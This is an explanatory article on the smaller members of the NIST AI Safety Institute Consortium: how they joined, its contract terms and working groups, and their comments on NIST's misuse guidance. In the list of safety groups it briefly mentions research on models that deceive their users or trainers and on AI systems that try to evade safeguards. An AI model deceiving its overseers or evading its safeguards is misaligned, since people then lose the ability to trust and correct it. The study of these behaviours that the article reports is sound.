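# Universities, civil-society groups and smaller members of the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium

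## What was the consortium, and on what terms could a small organization join?

The AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) is a group of organizations that work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, on ways to measure and manage the risks of artificial intelligence. NIST announced it on 2 November 2023 and renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in 2026. Most of its members are universities, research nonprofits, advocacy groups, standards bodies, startups, small consultancies and public bodies, though the best known are large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. NIST offered the smaller members the same standard contract as the large companies.

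### NIST, the institute and the executive order

NIST is a measurement agency and does not regulate AI companies. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Annual Report on Technology Transfer* (2025), NIST and its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, have supplied American industry with measurement techniques and technical tools for more than a century. In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI systems. To apply the framework, organizations need ways to test whether a system is safe, fair or reliable, and NIST acknowledged that it needed to improve its ability to evaluate AI systems.

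President Biden set a timetable for that work in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Three days later, in its call for collaborators, NIST (2023) listed its main assignments under the order: write a generative AI companion to the framework, covering systems that produce text, images and other content; prepare guidance on watermarking and authenticating content; start an initiative on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities; and create test environments. *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), a set of slides by NIST's chief AI advisor, gives due dates for these and related tasks from 26 June 2024 to 26 January 2025.

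The government announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after the order. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023), in *At the Direction of President Biden*, said that NIST would lead the institute, which would evaluate the most advanced AI models and help develop standards for their safety, security and testing. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the plan at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Sandle and Shepardson (2023), in *US to launch its own AI safety institute*, reported that she told the audience she would almost certainly be calling on people in academia and industry to take part.

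NIST issued the call the next day in a Federal Register notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). It wanted the consortium to help build "a new measurement science" for AI, meaning agreed methods and metrics that different organizations could apply and compare. It also said it would use the members' resources and capabilities to meet the requirements of the executive order. From the start, then, the consortium was meant to do open-ended scientific work and to help produce government documents by set deadlines.

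NIST already had consortia on genome editing, reference genomes and microbial testing. At a workshop on 17 November 2023, Tabassi and Taylor (2023), in *A USAISI Workshop*, described these as partnerships on "pre-competitive" problems, which rival firms can solve together because the solution gives none of them an edge. NIST's opening remarks that day, published as *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop*, gave another reason for a broad membership: "No one organization knows the 'answer.'" The speaker added that the solution could not be secret, because trust in AI would depend on open knowledge of what makes it safe.

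In February 2024 VentureBeat reported that the source of the institute's funding was still unclear. A bipartisan group of senators had asked for $10 million to help set it up, but the outcome of that request was not known. Rumman Chowdhury, a former head of AI ethics work at Twitter, told the outlet that the executive order had created an "unfunded mandate". The institute therefore needed its members' labour and was poorly placed to pay for it.

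### From letter to contract

An organization applied by sending a letter of interest through a web form, by email or on paper. NIST asked for contact details, the role the organization would play, the specific expertise it would bring, and the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use. Applicants had to leave out proprietary information, because NIST would not treat anything in the letters as confidential business material.

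An applicant did not need to own an AI model. The notice opened participation to organizations that could contribute "expertise, products, data, and/or models", and the "and/or" meant that expertise alone could qualify. NIST named 17 areas of expertise and asked for one or more of them. Some were engineering subjects, such as AI system design, deployment and red-teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find its failures). Others came from the social sciences or from policy work:

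- AI fairness and AI governance
- socio-technical methodologies, which study a system together with the people and institutions around it
- psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits and abilities
- economic analysis and workforce skills
- human-AI teaming and interaction

This breadth mattered to smaller members that had no model or computing cluster to offer. A civil-rights group could offer knowledge of how automated decisions harm people, and a psychology department could offer experience in designing valid tests. For organizations with physical resources, NIST also listed infrastructure support and space to host researchers, workshops and conferences.

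NIST committed to choosing among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. This rule favours organizations that watch the Federal Register and can answer quickly, and the press release gave them only until 2 December 2023, one month after the notice. In practice, the window stayed open longer. NIST had promised in the notice to accept letters on an ongoing basis, and TechRepublic reported an application period of about ten weeks, from 2 November 2023 to 15 January 2024. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) gives the same closing date but misprints the opening year as 2024.

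More than 600 letters arrived in that period, according to the same FAQ, which also told applicants that NIST would notify them when they had been "selected or declined". NIST therefore did more than accept letters in the order they arrived, but neither the notice nor the FAQ gives grounds for turning down a complete letter. The notice suggests that an applicant's skills mattered, because NIST planned to begin work once it had enough letters to cover "all the necessary components and capabilities". A late applicant with a rare skill may have had a better chance than the first-come rule implies.

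An organization that NIST selected then had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract that federal laboratories use for joint research with outside partners. When NIST announced the first cohort on 8 February 2024, the consortium had more than 200 members, including nonprofits and state and local governments. By June it had more than 280, according to Tabassi's slides. NIST's *FY 24 Technology Partnerships Office Yearbook* reports 297 signed AISIC agreements for the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. No other NIST consortium in the yearbook signed more than 18 that year. The AISIC total was about a quarter of the 1,212 new CRADAs of all kinds that the U.S. Department of Commerce reported for NIST in the same period.

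More than 600 letters led to 297 agreements, so fewer than half of the applicants became members in the first year. The counts do not separate applicants that NIST declined from those that lost interest or decided against joining after reading the contract.

### What a member signed

NIST published a template of the consortium's CRADA in December 2023. At the November workshop, Tabassi and Taylor had said that "everyone signs the same one". With a uniform contract, a small nonprofit did not have to negotiate with a federal agency, but it also took on obligations that NIST had not scaled to its size.

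The fee was $1,000 a year, which was trivial for a large company and modest for a university department. Under the template, NIST did not fund members, so each organization had to cover its own staff time. For a small group this was probably the larger expense, since a few days of one researcher's time can cost more than the annual fee.

The template required an intellectual contribution from each member, so payment alone was not enough. It also said members were expected to serve in at least one of the working groups that carried out the technical work. A company with a large policy staff could send people to several groups, but an advocacy organization with one employee working on AI had to choose, and would hear less about the work of the other groups.

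The template provided for steering committees but left NIST the final say over assignments and decisions. Members advised and drafted, but none, large or small, had a vote that could bind the agency. On paper, a two-person consultancy had the same standing as a large technology company, and the influence of either would depend on the quality and quantity of its work or on its relations with NIST staff.

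Under the federal statute, as PolicyRisk summarizes it, a laboratory can offer its CRADA partners options on patents or exclusive rights in a chosen field, which is one of the usual attractions of such an agreement. The consortium's template instead put inventions in the public domain, where anyone may use them without a licence. This suited the project's stated aim of open, shared methods of measurement. A startup that sells a testing tool or a university that licenses its research had more reason to be careful about what it developed inside a consortium project than an advocacy group or a standards body, which seldom has patents to lose.

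Members also had to indemnify the government, which means they promised to cover the cost of certain claims against it. Of the uniform contract's terms, this one affected members most unequally. A small charity may have neither the lawyers nor the insurance that a large company has for such promises, and its directors would have to weigh a risk that is unlikely but hard to estimate. Other clauses covered publication and amendments to the agreement.

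Some public bodies could not sign a CRADA because another law prevented it. NIST had listed other government agencies among the collaborators it wanted, along with companies, universities and nonprofits, and the statute allows federal laboratories to make CRADAs with other agencies and with state and local governments. Where another law stood in the way, NIST could, at its discretion, admit the organization under a separate, non-CRADA agreement. A public body could not tell from the notice whether the fee, the invention rule or the indemnity would still apply, because the notice does not give the terms of that agreement. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, issued in July 2026, includes the same alternative in almost the same words. It also limits membership to legal entities, which excludes independent researchers acting on their own behalf.

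### The working groups

NIST used the November workshop, which people could attend online or in person, partly to find out what working groups its future members needed. NIST's *A USAISI Workshop* (2023) lists "defining key community needs for working groups" among the topics. At the workshop, the agency proposed four groups. Three dealt with generative AI, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI capabilities. The fourth, "Society and Technology", would have covered standards and the practical use of the AI Risk Management Framework.

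By June 2024 the consortium had five groups, as Tabassi listed them:

- Risk Management for Generative AI
- Synthetic Content, a subject that at the workshop had taken in the authentication, detection and labelling of AI-made material, including deepfakes
- Capability Evaluations, on testing what AI systems can do
- Red-Teaming, which the November proposal had placed inside the evaluation group
- Safety and Security

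The final set of groups no longer included "Society and Technology." It followed the executive order closely, and Tabassi's slide describes the groups as a means to "sustain, scale, and implement" elements of the order. For example, work on generative AI risk matched NIST's duty to publish a companion to the framework, and the group on synthetic content matched its duty to report on ways to authenticate such content.

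The change had practical consequences for the smaller members. NIST's notice had asked for expertise in fairness, psychometrics and socio-technical methods, and had listed the study of "how humans make sense of and engage with AI in different contexts" among the consortium's tasks. None of the five groups was devoted to that study. A member with this expertise could still apply it, since risk management raises questions of fairness and any evaluation raises questions of valid measurement. But it had to do so within a group that had another purpose, and under a contract that let NIST decide where members served.

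Tying the groups to the order also made them dependent on it. The order was revoked on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it, according to a note to the US Code on CustomsMobile.

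## Which universities, nonprofits, startups and public bodies joined?

NIST named the first members in a list dated 7 February 2024, the day before it announced the consortium. The list has 225 entries but 224 members, because Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI systems, appears under both B and H.

The list gives only members' names, not their type, size or home country. The breakdown below counts each member once, by its main activity. A university's centre or laboratory counts as a university, and two centres of one university count as two entries because NIST listed them separately. Trade associations have their own row, although many are nonprofits. Two large nonprofit hospital groups count as companies.

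| Type of member | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and hospital groups | 118 | Google, Pfizer, Kaiser Permanente, Credo AI, BABL AI |
| Universities and their centres | 38 | Cornell University, Scripps College, Purdue's Governance and Responsible AI Lab |
| Think tanks, research institutes and other nonprofits | 18 | RAND Corporation, Data & Society, SecureBio, CivAI |
| Standards, open-source and professional bodies | 15 | IEEE, MLCommons, Free Software Foundation |
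| Civil-rights, labour, digital-rights and community groups | 12 | UnidosUS, AFL-CIO Technology Institute, Queer in AI |
| Trade associations and industry coalitions | 12 | Bank Policy Institute, Frontier Model Forum, National Retail Federation |
| AI safety research groups | 7 | METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research |
| Public bodies | 4 | California Department of Technology, New York Public Library |
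| **Total** | **224** | |

Some members fit more than one row. The Future of Privacy Forum, for instance, is a think tank that also works on digital rights. The Coalition for Health AI brings together hospitals and technology companies, but it also writes guidance that resembles a standard. Moving such members would change each of the smaller rows by two or three entries.

Companies made up 118 of the members, just over half. About 50 of them appear to be startups, small consultancies or small specialist firms, though this is a rough estimate. Together with the 106 members in the other rows, these smaller companies made up about seven in ten members. That share includes trade associations, so it somewhat overstates how many members were independent of large companies. For example, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one of these associations, the Frontier Model Forum, and were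 also members themselves.

### Universities

The 38 university entries come from 36 institutions, since the University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo each appear twice. USC Viterbi (2024), the University of Southern California's engineering school, put the number of universities at about 30. A stricter definition could explain the difference, because the 36 include a medical college, several research laboratories and the Atlanta University Center Consortium, a group of historically Black institutions counted here as one.

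Twenty-four entries name a whole institution. They range from large research universities, such as Johns Hopkins, Texas A&M and Ohio State, to Scripps College, a small liberal arts college in California, and Capitol Technology University in Maryland. The other 14 name a particular school, laboratory or centre. These tell more about what NIST was getting:

- Georgetown took part through its Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. CSET offered expertise in policies for the responsible, safe and reliable deployment of AI tools.
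- One of Oklahoma's two entries was a national institute that studies trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceanography.
- Wichita State joined through its National Institute for Aviation Research.
- Duquesne University's entry was the Carl G. Grefenstette Center for Ethics.
- Stanford's single entry names three centres, which cover human-centred AI, large general-purpose models, and regulation.

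News reports sometimes left out which part of a university had joined. FedScoop's *Commerce launches AI safety consortium with more than 200 stakeholders* lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a participant, but the February 2024 list names only MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly on national security. A university's name on the list is therefore weak evidence that its best-known AI researchers took part. Even an entry for a whole university may have represented only one professor's team.

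### Safety researchers and rights groups

Seven members were nonprofits working mainly on AI safety in the narrower sense, meaning the prevention of serious accidents, misuse and loss of control as AI systems become more capable. All are small beside the companies whose models they study:

- METR, formerly ARC Evals, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks without human help.
- Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people who use or train them.
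- Redwood Research, in Berkeley, studies how to get safe work out of an AI system that might be trying to evade its safeguards.
- FAR AI, also in Berkeley, looks for weaknesses in AI systems and for ways to make them more robust.
- The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, combines technical research with public advocacy. In 2023 it organized a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
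- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies policy for advanced AI. According to Schuett, in *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, it began at the University of Oxford in 2018 and became an independent nonprofit in 2021.
- SaferAI, a French nonprofit, works on risk management for AI developers.

Apollo Research, GovAI and SaferAI are European, so the consortium had foreign members from the start. At the launch, NIST had said it would work with organizations from "like-minded nations". These seven groups' specialities were closer to the consortium's work on capability evaluations and red-teaming than most members' were.

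The 12 civil-rights, labour, digital-rights and community groups were concerned with how AI systems already affect people who apply for jobs, homes, loans or public benefits. The National Fair Housing Alliance fights discrimination in housing. UnidosUS is a large Latino civil-rights organization. The Leadership Conference Education Fund, the research and education arm of a broad civil-rights coalition, joined through its Center for Civil Rights and Technology. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, linked to the main federation of American unions, was the only labour organization on the list.

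Two of the digital-rights groups were established Washington advocates, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). In comments to NIST, EPIC mentions its membership alongside a decade of advocacy for "clear, commonsense, and actionable AI regulations". NIST is not a regulator, so the consortium could not meet EPIC's main demand, but EPIC could still try to influence the measurements that later rules might depend on.

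The remaining groups were less well known. Queer in AI is an organization of LGBTQ+ AI researchers. The Hispanic Tech and Telecommunications Partnership is a coalition of Hispanic organizations. Taraaz researches technology and human rights, and AIandYou teaches marginalized communities about AI. LA Tech4Good offers training in the ethical use of data, while Benefits Data Trust used data to help people claim public benefits. These groups knew the people affected by automated decisions, but few had laboratories or engineers for testing models.

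Other nonprofits in the consortium worked in a range of fields. CivAI (2024), based in Berkeley, presented itself as a nonprofit that prepares state and local governments for AI security risks. SecureBio works on preventing engineered pandemics. Data & Society studies the social effects of technology, and the Institute for Progress is a think tank that promotes faster scientific and technological progress. RAND and SRI International are much larger research organizations with long records of government contracts.

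### Standards bodies and open-source groups

The standards and benchmarking organizations that joined had experience getting competitors to agree on common methods, which NIST wanted from the consortium. IEEE, an international association of engineers, publishes technical standards. BSI Group America belongs to the group that runs Britain's national standards body. MLCommons runs shared benchmarks, which let developers compare systems on the same tasks. It had formed a working group on AI safety in late 2023, and said few organizations were better suited than it was to lead on standardized measurement of AI safety.

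UL Research Institutes, which came from product testing, took part through its Digital Safety Research Institute. In UL Research Institutes' announcement, *Digital Safety Research Institute Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*, the institute cited UL's 130-year history and argued for independent assessment of digital products. Two other members worked on computer security. OWASP publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, including those in applications built on language models, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance collects reports of failures in AI systems.

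The open-source members included LF AI & Data, a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source AI projects. EleutherAI began as a volunteer group that trained language models and released them publicly, and Common Crawl maintains a free archive of web pages that developers use as training data. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for the right to run, study and change software, is a more surprising member because AI testing is not its main work. Two professional bodies also joined. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society brought knowledge of how people use machines, and the Society of Actuaries Research Institute brought knowledge of how insurers price risk.

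### Auditors, startups and small consultancies

Many of the small firms sold services that a national approach to AI measurement could make more valuable. According to AIwire (2024), BABL AI audits AI systems for bias, safety and ethical risk. O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, does similar work. Credo AI and Trustible sell software that helps companies track their AI systems and the rules that apply to them. Robust Intelligence, Preamble and Cranium AI worked on protecting AI systems from attack.

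Auditing firms had practical experience to contribute and a commercial interest in the result, because they could offer clients any testing method NIST settled on. The large companies whose models might be tested with NIST's methods also had both, but they may prefer cheaper tests, while auditors gain from more demanding ones.

Other startups were more specialized. Modulate makes tools for detecting abuse in voice chat, Trufo works on marking and verifying digital content, and NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites. Gryphon Scientific was a consultancy on biological risk. Elicit, which builds an AI research assistant, joined as a developer of AI products. Very small consultancies, such as Erika Britt Consulting and Civic Hacker, also joined. The list includes companies outside technology too, such as Beck's Superior Hybrids, which sells seeds to farmers.

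### Public bodies

Public bodies were the smallest group, with four members. Two were state technology offices, California's Department of Technology and Kansas's Office of Information Technology Services. The third was the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the largest public health insurance programmes. The fourth, the New York Public Library, is legally a private nonprofit, but it belongs here because it provides a public service with substantial public funding.

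The February 2024 list includes the California and Kansas offices, both under S for "State of", but no legislature or association of legislators. GovTech, a publication on technology in government, named both offices in its report on the launch. The law firm Husch Blackwell wrote after the launch that the list "does not mention any state governments or state legislative organizations", which is correct only for the legislative organizations.

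The firm also reasonably warned that states could produce a patchwork of AI laws if the consortium did not involve them. The consortium included technology offices from only two of the 50 states, and these offices buy and run government computer systems, while legislators write the laws. NIST said at the launch that the consortium included "state and local governments", but the list has no entry in the name of a city or county.

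### Provisional members

NIST marked five entries "Provisional Member": the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the Coalition for Health AI, the consultancy Lucid Privacy Group, the AI developer Stability AI, and Thomson Reuters. The list does not define the term. Membership depended on a signed agreement, so it probably means that NIST had accepted these five but the paperwork was incomplete.

A case from Illinois fits this reading. The Grainger College of Engineering's *Grainger Engineering's Information and Intelligence group announces participation* (14 May 2024) reports that a research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign became a provisional member on 8 February. The group is not on the list dated one day earlier. It may have waited until its contract was final to announce its membership. The Coalition for Health AI and Thomson Reuters (listed as its subsidiary West Publishing)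 appear on the October 2026 list without the label, which also suggests that the status was temporary.

### Growth during 2024

The consortium kept growing after NIST stopped taking applications in January 2024. It had 224 members in February. Tabassi's slides list more than 280 by June, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* reports more than 290 in December. Most of the year's net growth therefore came between February and June.

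The new members had probably already sent letters to NIST. While NIST was not accepting new letters, it told earlier applicants that they were "still eligible for membership". Organizations that had missed the deadline had to wait. In December 2024, NIST still had no open application process and expected to start one in 2025.

Later sources give a lower figure. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes growth from about 200 members to about 280 by May 2026, and NIST's page for the renamed consortium lists "more than 280" members. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that membership fell, because NIST may have reused its figure from June 2024.

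### Who arrived later

NIST keeps its membership list on a single web page, last updated on 20 October 2026. The page gives no joining dates. Without a dated list from between February 2024 and October 2026, the main way to find members that joined later is to look for names on the October 2026 list that are missing from the February 2024 one.

Renamed members complicate the comparison. Indiana University is now listed as "Trustees of Indiana University" and George Mason University as its research foundation, while MIT's entry no longer specifies Lincoln Laboratory. "Danaher Corporation (formerly DH Diagnostics LLC)" is probably also an old member under another name, although it looks new. The February 2024 list places Beckman Coulter, a Danaher company, among the Ds, where "DH Diagnostics" would fall alphabetically.

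Setting aside such cases leaves 54 new names. Thirteen are universities or parts of them, including the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Virginia, Northeastern University and the University of Texas at Austin. Two of the 13 are foreign, the University of Genoa in Italy and the Digital Environment Research Institute at Queen Mary University of London. In Queen Mary's announcement, David Leslie, the research institute's ethics professor, described the consortium as a chance to shape AI responsibly instead of "succumbing to AI doomsaying".

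Five of the new names are research or advocacy nonprofits:

- The World Privacy Forum researches privacy and the governance of data. Its work on India's Aadhaar identity system was cited by that country's Supreme Court.
- Black in AI supports Black researchers in the field. As Black in AI tells it, the group grew out of a 2016 conference where the computer scientist Timnit Gebru counted six Black people among 5,500 attendees.
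- The Future Society works on AI governance.
- The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, an Israeli organization, studies large-scale risks to humanity.
- The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

Thirty-three of the new names are companies. Several are large, such as Boeing, Oracle and Lockheed Martin, but some smaller firms test AI systems or supply what testers need. Gray Swan specializes in red-teaming, Vals AI runs benchmarks, and Pattern Labs, which trades as Irregular, tests the security risks of advanced models. Prolific recruits people for online studies. The remaining three are the Consumer Technology Association, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government.

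Few of these members have a known joining date. The World Privacy Forum announced its membership on 13 May 2024 (*WPF announces participation in the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, 2024), one day before the Illinois group announced its own. The timing suggests that NIST completed a batch of agreements that spring. Other members may have joined much later, because NIST called for new members in May 2026.

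The comparison also misses every organization that joined after February 2024 and left before October 2026. Membership grew from 224 to more than 290 by December 2024, so at least 67 organizations joined in that period, but only 54 new names appear on the later list. If NIST counted members the same way throughout, at least a dozen of the organizations that joined in 2024 were no longer on the list by October 2026. The number is higher if any of the 54 joined after the new call.

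The Future of Life Institute joined after the first list of members was published. Crouse (2024), in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, called it "an interesting omission" from that list. The institute was already prominent in debates on AI risk, having published an open letter in 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The omission does not show that NIST had turned it down, since the institute may not have applied or its letter to NIST may still have been pending.

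The Future of Life Institute did not need to be a member to address NIST. On 21 February 2024, two weeks after the date of the list, it answered a public request for information with recommendations on military uses of AI, red-teaming, open models and minimum criteria for unacceptable risks (*FLI response to NIST request for information*, 2024). It was a member by October 2026, and may have come in with the backlog of 2024 or applied after the call of May 2026.

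## What work did these members do?

Evidence of the members' work comes from three sources. When they joined, many members announced what they would contribute. A few documents from 2024 and later describe work inside the consortium. Some members sent NIST written comments on its draft guidance. The comments give the most detail, although organizations outside the consortium could submit them too.

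### What universities offered

Most universities named the institutes and researchers that would take part. Few committed themselves to a particular test, dataset or report.

Nolan (2024), in *UAlbany Partners on New U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, reported that the University at Albany would bring to the consortium supercomputing and the experience of its Center for Advanced Red Teaming, which had run exercises on four continents since 2019. Brandon Behlendorf, the centre's director, wanted to help build standards for red-teaming AI. The rest of the university's plan closely followed NIST's wording for the consortium's tasks. It included studying AI where society and technology meet, a subject that had no working group of its own by June 2024.

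The University of Oklahoma (2024) offered an unusual speciality, trustworthy AI for weather research. Amy McGovern's weather institute would take part, along with the Data Institute for Societal Challenges, led by David Ebert. Weather is a useful field for studying trust in AI because researchers can soon check a forecast against what happened. But the university did not explain how its methods would apply to generative systems, the consortium's main focus. It promised only that the Data Institute would help shape guidelines for industry standards.

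Texas A&M University, in *Making AI Safer*, described its team in more detail than its tasks. Nick Duffield, the director of its data science institute, would lead a team from eight units, including engineering, public health, architecture and high-performance computing. The university listed the consortium's five areas of work but did not say which units would work on which, so the role of some, such as architecture, is hard to infer.

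The Atlanta University Center offered a network of institutions through its AUC Data Science Initiative, which described itself as the hub for historically Black colleges and universities in AI and data science. Talitha Washington, the initiative's director, promised to involve those colleges in developing and implementing the AI Risk Management Framework. This was the broadest of the four offers, and a single research laboratory would have had difficulty matching it.

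Some members already had close ties to the government. The University of Maryland put two institutes in charge of its consortium work (*UMD Joins National Consortium Dedicated to Improving AI Trustworthiness and Safety*, 2024). One started in 2023 with $20 million from the National Science Foundation and NIST. The other does research for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. NIST did not pay members for consortium work, so an institute with this kind of public funding could probably spare staff more easily than a small charity.

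Some nonprofits described their work in terms as general as the universities' were. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said it was proud to "help shape frameworks" for AI safety (FAS, 2024). One practical reason for such caution was that NIST had the final say over assignments, so a new member could not safely promise a particular result.

### What happened inside the consortium

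The fullest official account of the members' work is NIST's short report on the first in-person plenary, held in December 2024. Of these five universities, only the University of Maryland appears in the report, as the host.

The date of the meeting is uncertain. NIST gives 7 December, a Saturday, while *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024) gives 3 December, a Tuesday, which seems more likely for a working meeting. Werner describes a members-only event, open to in-person and online attendance, with representatives from 280 organizations. That figure is so close to the size of the whole consortium that it may be the number of members rather than attendees.

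NIST reported that members presented work on three subjects:

- **A voluntary reporting template.** Members had studied how organizations could use a shared form to report on their management of generative AI risks. The form was for use with NIST AI 600-1, the generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework. A common format would make it easier to compare one organization's practices with another's.
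- **Chemical and biological misuse.** Members looked for ways to improve tests of whether a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, could help someone cause chemical or biological harm. They covered what a model can do, how an attacker might use it, and how to design the evaluations.
- **Safeguards.** Members assessed the difficulties of preventing deliberate misuse of models that developers offer as an online service, and proposed next steps.

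NIST introduced these as examples, so members may have presented other work too. It did not name the presenters or publish their findings with the report. SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific, for instance, had expertise in biological risk, but their membership alone does not show that they worked on the second subject. NIST later confirmed that a group on that subject had existed. When it reorganized the consortium into six task groups in May 2026, it said it was "restarting" the one on chemical and biological security.

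Few individual participants are known by name. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, belonged to Task Force 5.1, part of the working group on safety and security, according to his biography in Schuett, Williams and colleagues' *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of comments to NIST. His membership shows that a small foreign nonprofit had a place in the technical work, but the biography does not describe the task force's assignment or his part in it.

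Borhane Blili-Hamelin, a senior consultant at the auditing firm BABL AI, attended the plenary. He told Werner that the consortium gave outside organizations "a persistent space" to collaborate on the science of AI evaluation. He also praised NIST's staff and said the meeting had left him hopeful. His comments suggest that at least one small firm valued taking part, but they appeared in his employer's own publicity and do not mention any specific work by the firm.

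The LF AI & Data Foundation, one of the open-source members, reported that people from its Generative AI Commons community had joined all five working groups. Joining is little evidence of how much they contributed.

### What members asked NIST to change

The smaller members' views are much easier to trace in their comments on NIST AI 800-1, the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on "dual-use" foundation models. These models are, or could easily become, very good at tasks that seriously threaten public safety. The voluntary guidance covers deliberate misuse, such as using a model to develop a biological weapon, attack computer networks or create sexual images of real people without their consent. The institute released the first draft in July 2024, and NIST (2024) asked for public comments by 9 September.

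Three of the consortium's advocacy and policy research members objected that the draft excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination, in which a model produces false information that looks plausible. In their *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), CDT and Data & Society argued that people can misuse a model in order to discriminate. They added that the harms the draft already covered affect some groups more than others. For example, sexual images made without consent disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people.

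CDT and Data & Society pointed out that automated filters for training data often remove a disproportionate share of images of LGBTQ+ people. If tools for detecting abusive images also worked badly for this group, they would fail to protect some of the people most at risk. The two organizations therefore wanted developers to consult social scientists, advocacy groups and likely targets of misuse, as well as technical experts.

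EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) based its case more on security, arguing that attackers can exploit a model's biases to reconstruct parts of its training data, or insert new biases to change its outputs. It gave the hypothetical example of an attack on models used in finance that distorts transactions and destabilizes markets. The argument fitted the draft's purpose well because it treated bias as a route to the kinds of harm the institute already wanted to prevent.

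EPIC also objected to the institute's suggestion that some safeguards might be viable even if they reduced users' privacy. It wanted privacy included in all seven objectives of the guidance and proposed specific changes, such as having red teams test whether a model exposes personal data. It offered to discuss its comments with NIST "either directly or through the AISIC", but there is no public record of whether it did so through the consortium.

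The GovAI researchers, who wrote in their own names and not on behalf of GovAI, accepted the draft's focus on misuse but wanted more precise instructions. Schuett and colleagues described the first draft as asking a developer to decide how much risk was acceptable, estimate the risk from its model, and release the model only if the estimate was low enough. They considered such estimates too unreliable to determine whether a model should be released. They wanted developers to test for specific dangerous capabilities and release a model only if it lacked them or had adequate protections. Developers can measure capabilities more reliably than overall risk, but a capability matters only because of the harm it might lead to, so the researchers still wanted risk estimates to guide the choice of capability limits.

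They also recommended a "safety case" for the most capable models, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. Another request concerned AI agents, which pursue complex goals with little human instruction. Because an agent can act on its surroundings, a developer that checks only its written output could miss evidence of misuse.

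The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. The table compares the main requests with the draft's text.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cover bias and discrimination | CDT and Data & Society; EPIC | No. Developers should use other NIST guidance for risks outside its scope. |
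| Include privacy in all seven objectives | EPIC | Only in small part. The recommended practices mention users' privacy only under monitoring for misuse. |
| Use expert red teams in realistic conditions | CDT and Data & Society | Yes. Developers should also consider the team's independence and diversity of perspectives. |
| Consult social scientists and affected groups | CDT and Data & Society | Partly. Developers should consult experts and engage civil society, but social scientists are not mentioned. |
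| Base release decisions on capabilities | Schuett and colleagues | Partly. Developers should match protections to capabilities, but the glossary does not define thresholds. |
| Prepare safety cases for the most capable models | Schuett and colleagues | Not by name, though developers should justify their protections with evidence. |
| Adapt monitoring to AI agents | Schuett and colleagues | No. The monitoring practices do not mention agents. |
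| Address downstream developers and computing providers | Schuett and colleagues | Yes, in a section on the AI supply chain. |

In choosing which requests to adopt, the institute favored those that made its existing approach more practical over those that widened its scope. The results do not show how much influence any single member had. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credited feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society but did not mention the consortium.

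Some of that feedback came from outside the membership. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group on neither the February 2024 nor the October 2026 list, also responded to the first draft. Its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) noted the need for future guidance on accidents and on AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. When several organizations ask for similar changes, readers cannot tell from the finished text which of them persuaded NIST.

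CDT was satisfied with much of the new draft, which it called "a marked improvement" in its March 2025 *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It said that the institute had taken up several of CDT's themes, and it particularly welcomed the recommendations for companies other than the original developers.

CDT softened its position on bias. Six months earlier, it and Data & Society had warned that leaving out discriminatory misuse would be "a significant failure". CDT now accepted that one document could not practically cover every risk, and asked that developers not neglect the risks left out. It still wanted the institute to recommend involving independent experts, including social scientists, at more stages of the process. It also asked for monitoring methods that show developers only anonymized, combined data about what users had typed.

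### Why so little of the work is public

The members' contract partly explains why the record of the consortium's own work is so sparse compared with these detailed comments. The CRADA template barred members from disclosing results before NIST had published the collective results. This could prevent one member from releasing joint work too early or taking credit for it, but it also let NIST decide when, and in practice whether, outsiders would see that work.

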